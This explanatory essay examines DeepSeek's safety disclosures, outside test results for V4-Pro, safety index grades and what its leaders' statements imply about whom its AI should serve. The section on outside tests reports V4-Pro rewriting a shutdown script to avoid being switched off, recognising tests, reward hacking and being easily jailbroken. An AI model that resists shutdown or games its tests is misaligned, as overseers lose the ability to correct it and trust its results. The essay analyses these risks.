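*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, with Liang as a corresponding author. The paper includes a safety evaluation, discusses jailbreaks and the risks of open weights, and recommends running the model with an external filter on requests and answers.

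As the paper's corresponding author, Liang answered for it to the journal and its readers, so he almost certainly knew what it said about risk. His role is better evidence of what he knew than his silence in interviews, and the paper predates the investor meeting by eight months. The paper doesn't show how much the risks worried him, because peer reviewers often ask for material that researchers would not have added themselves.

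A school that runs R1 for its pupils could use the filter to block requests for drug recipes, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Singer mentioned reports that an earlier DeepSeek model had already given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

The V4 report, which has no section on safety, was a step back in openness from the R1 paper.

DeepSeek has been fairly candid about some of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company acknowledging that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of that training. A model trained on those answers could learn facts from them and also pick up some of OpenAI's choices about what to refuse. Stanford CRFM also found that DeepSeek had not made clear whether it collected material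 such as e-books itself or took it from existing public datasets.

### The outside tests of V4-Pro

The most detailed safety results for a DeepSeek model are in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, and the two agreed the fee beforehand. Concordia AI, which evaluates and advises on AI safety in China, designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. An assessor may still hope for repeat business, but several of the results are unflattering enough to suggest that Concordia AI wasn't lenient.

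The testers compared the August version of V4-Pro with the April version and with the rival models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They looked at cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, V4-Pro was less capable than the best closed models and the best open ones.

V4-Pro was still capable enough to cause concern. It could help people find and exploit software weaknesses, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure or interpret a DNA sequence. It was less likely than its predecessor to try to persuade people on harmful topics, but clearly more likely to do so than the other models.

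These results partly support DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights, because an attacker could already download a more capable model. But Concordia AI warned that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use. Suppose a strong model can solve 80% of an attacker's problems but refuses nine requests out of ten, while a weaker one can solve 50% and refuses only four out of ten. The attacker gets

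0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

of the problems solved by the first model and

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

by the second. The numbers are invented, but V4-Pro did turn out to be easy to talk round. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the extra safeguards around a model, improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points. With them V4-Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

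In tests without guardrails, V4-Pro rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being switched off; it did this in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with guardrails. CAICT's report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, but the two set-ups may differ too much to compare the rates.

Concordia AI advised caution because V4-Pro often seemed to recognise that it was in this kind of test. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the script as a puzzle it is supposed to solve, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. The immediate danger is small because the model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long. The danger would be larger in a model that helped build its own successor, as Liang hopes DeepSeek's models will.

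The testers also saw V4-Pro look up answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems properly. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work to reduce such reward hacking in agents.

The assessment came out more than three months after DeepSeek launched the August model, so it doesn't show whether the company kept its 2024 promise to test models before releasing them. DeepSeek had also moved V4-Pro's customers to V4.1-Flash in September, and Concordia AI's results may not apply to that model. The results matter most to people who still run V4-Pro's weights themselves.

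### The safety framework

DeepSeek had not published a frontier safety framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such a framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for, what results would worry it and what it will do then. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, and DeepSeek came eighth, ahead of only the French developer Mistral.

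The table compares its grades with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The top score is 4.3.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | D | F |
| Current harms | D+ | D− |
| Safety frameworks | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F |

The experts relied on public documents and a survey that DeepSeek did not return, so the grades measure what a company discloses as well as what it does. News reports in 2025 suggested that DeepSeek tested its models internally for dangers such as self-replication and cyberattack. Those reports are consistent with an F for risk assessment, because the panel could not credit tests whose results it never saw. For the same reason, the fall from D to F is weak evidence that DeepSeek became less careful.

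The institute's main complaint was that DeepSeek left safety to the Chinese government, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It urged the company to publish a framework and a whistle-blower policy. It gave Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu) the same advice in the same words, so it was criticising a common practice among Chinese developers more than DeepSeek in particular.

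A framework does not guarantee caution either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek posted its risk policy. That policy was at least the beginning of a framework. It made the vague promise of "appropriate" measures for open source somewhat more specific, because DeepSeek promised to test models without its own service's safeguards and to hold back weights in some circumstances. Testing without safeguards matters because V4-Pro tampered with shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails as with them.

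The stricter condition for releasing weights applies to models at the global frontier in a dangerous field. V4-Pro would probably not have counted as one, since Concordia AI found it behind the best models in all five areas. DeepSeek could therefore have published it under the new policy without showing a margin of safety, despite its weakness against jailbreaks.

It is unclear whether the policy is in force. DeepSeek may have taken the file down to correct a mistake, because someone posted it too early, or because the company or a regulator reconsidered. Press reports record the policy's main points, so DeepSeek could not easily deny having made them. But users can't hold the company to exact wording it no longer publishes, and a later version could be stricter or looser.

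### Jobs

Chen said in November 2025 that AI companies should warn the public which jobs were at risk. DeepSeek's release notes up to 13 November 2026 contain no such warning. The company could have published one elsewhere, though a warning that workers couldn't easily find would do little good.

None of the 2024 commitments required DeepSeek to publish one. Signatories promised to disclose their models' abilities and risks. A company could read that as covering the risk to bookkeepers, but the text does not mention employment. The 2025 revision added a promise to support AI education and skills training. Training helps people adapt, but they would choose courses better if they knew which skills were about to lose value.

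CAICT wrote that the probability of AI replacing jobs was hard to calculate and that industry could not deal with such effects alone. If the probability is hard to calculate, DeepSeek has reason to be careful about forecasts like Chen's, but it could still publish test results for particular kinds of work. Concordia AI's tests examined, for example, how V4-Pro responds to a shutdown script, but not whether it can do work such as preparing a company's accounts.

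## What the statements say about whom DeepSeek's AI should serve

DeepSeek's leaders have explained at length why they want AGI and why they publish their models, but only Chen, in his 2024 talk, has described how a model should deal with people whose values differ. As Thorbecke noted, DeepSeek doesn't put out long policy manifestos, so anything else its leaders think about whom the AI should serve has to be inferred from their remarks about motives, prices, jobs and speed. Those remarks support at least five readings, none of which establishes who may stop a model.

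### What recurs and what changes

All three speakers name AGI as the goal, but they use the term differently. In Gelonghui's text of the 2026 meeting, Liang says DeepSeek can aim at AGI even if people define it differently. A research team can work without an agreed definition, but the definition affects who benefits. A model that replaces bookkeepers mainly serves their employers, one that finds cancer drugs serves patients, and one that writes training code serves DeepSeek. Chen, Gao and Liang have each linked AGI to one of these kinds of model.

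Liang has also argued for low prices in all his long statements. In 2026, much as in 2024, he hoped AI would make production more efficient throughout society.

His support for openness has lasted too, though his reasons keep changing. In 2023 he wanted to prevent a monopoly, and in 2024 he talked about staff, reputation and China's technical ecosystem. By 2026 he was telling investors that the company's vision required open source. According to Huxiu's text, he said that Zhipu's openness felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had wanted to be open all along. Gao then defended openness as a way to reach AGI sooner. The policy has enough reasons behind it that it can survive the loss of one, but none of them concerns how a model should behave once someone has downloaded it.

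DeepSeek's finances have changed the most. According to Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), Liang's earlier principle was no fundraising, no listing and no commercialisation. DeepSeek has since raised outside money twice and begun preparing a stock market listing. Its stated goal stayed the same, which is mild evidence that the goal wasn't motivated by money, though the investors have no votes and could hardly have changed it.

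Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have not become more precise. Liang gave a range of two to ten years in 2024 and no date in 2026. Zhang reported that Gao joined DeepSeek because he believed AGI would come in his generation.

The speakers differ more in how urgent they think AGI is. Liang told investors that if the team stayed together, other problems would delay AGI by six months or a year at most. ChinaTalk thought he didn't sound like someone racing against time. Less than six months later, Gao called time the real opponent and talked about the patients who would die during a year's delay.

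### Whether the speakers disagree

Most of these statements address different questions, and one person could agree with all of them. Liang explained how DeepSeek would build and fund AGI, Chen described what it would do to workers, and Gao said why he wanted it soon. Tech360.tv reported that Chen reaffirmed DeepSeek's commitment to AGI at the same event where he gave his warning. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that people would end up "completely freed from work", which might sound good but would shake society to its core.

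These views would conflict when DeepSeek had to make a decision. Suppose it finishes a model that could replace most of a city's call-centre staff. Liang's 2024 test, whether a thing makes society more efficient, favours releasing it at once. Gao would want to publish the methods behind it immediately. Chen would want DeepSeek to warn the staff, which is much more useful before their employers can buy the model. A three-month wait might satisfy Chen, and it would do little harm to Gao's patients if DeepSeek published the methods in the meantime. But it would delay the gain in efficiency, and nothing Liang has said shows how much delay he would accept for the sake of the staff.

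### Curiosity without a target

Liang's 2023 interview suggests that DeepSeek wants to find out whether it can build AGI and has no settled view of whom that AGI should serve. ChinaTalk similarly concluded in 2026 that the pursuit of AGI seemed "inherently worthy" to him.

Wanning Sun, a media scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, gave a similar account in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025), published by the university's Australia-China Relations Institute. Sun thought Liang was motivated by innovation and by a wish to shake China's AI leaders out of their habits, and that he sounded neither in a hurry for money nor like a "poster child" for nation-building. The essay relies heavily on the two Waves interviews. It misdates the second to 2023, when it came out in July 2024, but fairly describes how Liang talks in both.

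A developer motivated by curiosity must still decide how AGI should be used. Curiosity as a motive also fits the later statements less well. Liang told investors that the founding team had wanted to do something useful for humanity, and his staff's cheers at a price cut had nothing to do with scientific curiosity.

### Benefit through cheap access

A better-supported reading is that DeepSeek's AI should serve everyone, and that the company does this by making it cheap and open. Liang's remarks on price fit this reading, as does most of the company's conduct, although it raised prices in 2026. According to Gelonghui, Liang said his colleagues were ordinary people who knew what it was like to pay for things, so they cared about costs that a commercial company would ignore. Global Times reported that when DeepSeek published DeepInfer in October, it said it hoped for an unprecedented expansion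 of AI services worldwide. Chen's website carries the tag "#AGIforEveryone".

Access determines who can give a model instructions, but not what the model should do when those instructions would hurt someone else. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a letter that falsely tells a tenant she has to leave within 24 hours. Cheap access gives the tenant some protection, because she can afford the same model and could ask it about her rights. But she may believe the letter and leave before she thinks of checking, so it still matters whether the model writes it.

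AI can also harm people who neither use it nor are the subject of a request. ChinaTalk reported on a December 2025 arbitration case in Beijing over the dismissal of an employee whose job a technology company had automated. The arbitrator found the dismissal unlawful and ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan. A cheaper model would have helped the employee far less than that ruling did, so if "everyone" includes such people, low prices are only part of serving them.

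### A shared core and chosen values

Chen's 2024 proposal is the only one of the five that directly addresses how a model should behave. Under it, a model would follow the user's values except where they conflict with core values that apply to everybody. How the model handled the landlord's letter would depend on whether those core values forbid deceiving people about their legal rights.

There is little evidence that this is DeepSeek's aim. Chen gave the talk more than two and a half years ago, neither Liang nor Gao is on record as repeating the idea, and DeepSeek's published training methods don't follow it. The proposal is better evidence of one researcher's view of what a model should do than of a company decision.

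Liang expected in 2024 that many companies would adapt a few basic models to different needs. If that happens, those companies, as well as individual users, would make some of the choices that Chen wanted to leave open. For example, a bank's customers might use a model that reflects the bank's values instead of their own.

### China's technological standing

In the 2024 interview, as translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that Chinese AI can't remain a follower forever. In 2026 he told investors that moving AI onto Chinese chips might be a "historic mission" (历史性的使命). ChinaTalk concluded that he had partly settled into the role of national champion, and that he bought Huawei's chips mainly to support the domestic hardware ecosystem.

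This seems to contradict Sun, who was writing on 4 February 2025, before Liang met Xi and well before the investor meeting. The two accounts are also closer than they seem. Liang said only that showing that Chinese chips have good enough software "may" (可能) be a mission, and he can want China to invent more without wanting to represent the state. Sun quotes him as saying that DeepSeek surprised Americans because a Chinese company had joined their game as an innovator, which is a remark about national standing but also describes a contribution to shared work.

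The aim of raising China's standing also leaves largely open whom a model should serve. A Chinese laboratory that discovered a malaria vaccine would bring China credit even if every dose went to Africa. The state could want much more than credit. It could want models that favour its positions, which Chinese law already requires to some extent, or models that help its security services. In his statements, Liang doesn't call for either or say what DeepSeek would do if the government did.

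### Models for DeepSeek's own research

The last reading comes from the investor meeting, where Liang said that models should be useful to DeepSeek's staff first. In the remarks that 腾讯科技 edited, he says he hopes AGI will help him develop the next model and expects continual learning to make DeepSeek's research much more efficient. This reading is the clearest about whose instructions count, at least for now, because the researchers who run the experiments also instruct the models.

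Liang treated this as a stage to be followed by robots that help ordinary people, so it doesn't rule out serving everyone later. But the order of the work can shape the result. If DeepSeek rewards a model mainly for advancing research, the model may learn to treat everything else as an obstacle, including the interests of the people it is supposed to serve later. The wording comes only from the unconfirmed transcript.

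### What the readings settle

The readings are compatible, since Liang could be curious about AGI, want everyone to have it, take pride in China's part in it and still want his own researchers to have the first useful version. The evidence best supports cheap access as what DeepSeek hopes to achieve, because Liang has repeated it for three years and has given up some revenue for it. But it is much less complete as an alignment target, as the table shows.

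| Reading | Whose instructions count | What is forbidden | Who may correct or stop the system | What a successor should inherit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Cheap access | Anyone who can use the service or run the weights | Open | Open, though no company should have a monopoly | Low running costs |
| Shared core | The user's, within the core | Whatever breaches the core; its contents are open | Open | The core, by implication |
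| National standing | Open | Open, apart from what Chinese law requires | Open, apart from regulators' powers in China | Ability to run well on Chinese chips |
| DeepSeek's research | DeepSeek's researchers first | Open | Presumably the same researchers | Skill at AI research |

The column on correction is the emptiest. Chen could fill it by making acceptance of shutdown part of the core, but the account of his talk doesn't mention this. The question already matters in practice, since V4-Pro rewrote its own shutdown script in some of Concordia AI's tests. An agent also needs to know who has the authority to stop it. If a hospital's night clerk and its head of IT give an agent opposite orders about whether to stop, "serve everyone" doesn't help it choose between them.

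### A successor with weaker limits

Suppose a future DeepSeek model is helping to train its successor. It tries a new mixture of training data, and the successor's score on a set of research problems rises from 60% to 66%. But the successor would also help with 200 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, up from 50. The older model can adopt the change, reject it, or report it and wait.

Liang's 2024 and 2026 statements somewhat support adopting it, because AGI is the goal and a model that is better at research brings the next model sooner. His goodwill towards the world is a reason against it, since some of the extra 150 answers could hurt people. He also told investors that each employee might understand the unwritten vision a little differently, so a model that asked two researchers could get two different answers. His habit of deciding by consensus is more useful here, because it is at least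 a reason to consult the staff before acting.

The 2023 interview offers the least guidance. A curious researcher would want to know why ability and caution had moved in opposite directions, and might find a mixture that kept both. That is a good reason to run more experiments, but it doesn't determine which version to keep if none of them finds one.

Chen's 2024 proposal gives the clearest ground for rejecting the change. If the lost refusals concerned making a virus, they would presumably belong to the core, and no gain in ability would justify losing them. If they concerned swearing in a novel, the matter would be one for users. The model would need the list of core values to tell the difference. It would also need a tolerance, because measured refusal rates vary by chance. With 1,000 test requests and a true rate of 95%, the standard error is

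√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

so a fall of half a point could easily be noise, while a fall of 15 points could not.

Chen's 2025 warning applies in principle, since he wanted companies to protect people, but his timetable may be too slow. Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence* (2025) quotes him as linking companies' "defender" role to a period 10 to 20 years away, when AI takes over the rest of people's work. Models could start building their successors well before then, during what he called the honeymoon.

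Gao's statements give reasons both for and against the new mixture. He wanted developers to adopt better methods quickly and publish them at once, and the new mixture is a better method if only research ability matters. Publishing it would also teach others how to gain ability by giving up refusals. But Gao also said that DeepSeek was studying how to limit what its open models can do, and someone doing that work would be unlikely to welcome the change.

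DeepSeek could settle the case with a short written rule. It might require the model to report any change that lowers refusals on a list of dangers by more than two points, and to wait for the head of AI governance to approve it. The rule would specify what is protected, who decides and what the successor inherits. None of the speakers has said anything incompatible with such a rule, though Gao might dislike the wait.

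In 暗涌Waves' 2023 interview, Liang voiced a dislike of written rules, which makes it less likely that anyone would write one. Managing by example can work for employees who see each other every day. A personal blog post, *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), explains why it works less well for AI agents. A vision can give them a direction, but it can't specify what material they may see, how many chips an experiment may use or who halts it when it goes wrong. DeepSeek could train a model on examples of its managers' decisions, but the examples would have to include cases in which someone accepted a less capable model to keep it safe.

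The tests DeepSeek has promised to run before release might still catch the weaker successor, but by then the model might already have used that successor to start work on the next version.

### A target that others can change

Even a complete target would apply fully only to the models DeepSeek runs itself. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who has them can retrain the model, decide whose instructions it follows, switch it on or off, and use it to build a successor. The rule about refusals, for example, would not bind a copy that someone else runs in São Paulo.

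This can be useful. A school that finds a model giving its pupils bad advice can correct its own copy without waiting for DeepSeek, and a hospital might add stricter limits than DeepSeek would have chosen. Alibaba's Liu Dayiheng said at Wuzhen that large companies may overlook minority languages and that openness lets others fill such gaps, Yicai Global reported. For someone who thinks no single company should decide what AI is for, these are good reasons to publish.

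A target is still useful to DeepSeek even though others can modify its open models, because it can set a core as the default and most people keep defaults. If 10,000 organisations run a model and 2% of them remove its core, the other 9,800 still have the core DeepSeek chose. Training also gives a model some values whether or not its developer chooses them, as R1 probably took on some of V3's preferences. If DeepSeek didn't choose a default, the training data would determine it.

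A default core works better against some harms than others. It would stop a father who asks his town council's chatbot how to lock up his daughter, because he is unlikely to retrain the model. It would do less against organised fraud, since the 200 organisations that remove the core will probably include many of the worst. It may do very little against a dangerous virus, because one altered copy of the model could be enough. A default core is worth having in every open model, but it isn't enough reason to publish a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

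DeepSeek has shown that it cares how its models run on other people's machines. According to Global Times, along with DeepInfer it released a component that converts requests into the format its models read, so that copies run by others respond to developers' software in the same way as the official service. The component handles formats rather than values, but a published test of the core would serve a similar purpose. A company that had retrained its copy could run the test to see whether the model still refused what it had refused before.

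People who use someone else's copy of DeepSeek's model have a harder problem, because the company supplying it could train in hidden behaviour, such as recommending its own loans, and still present the result as DeepSeek's model. Chen has published research on detecting such "backdoors" in language models. Someone who downloads the weights can compare the files with the official release, but a customer who uses the model only through a website has to trust the company that runs it.
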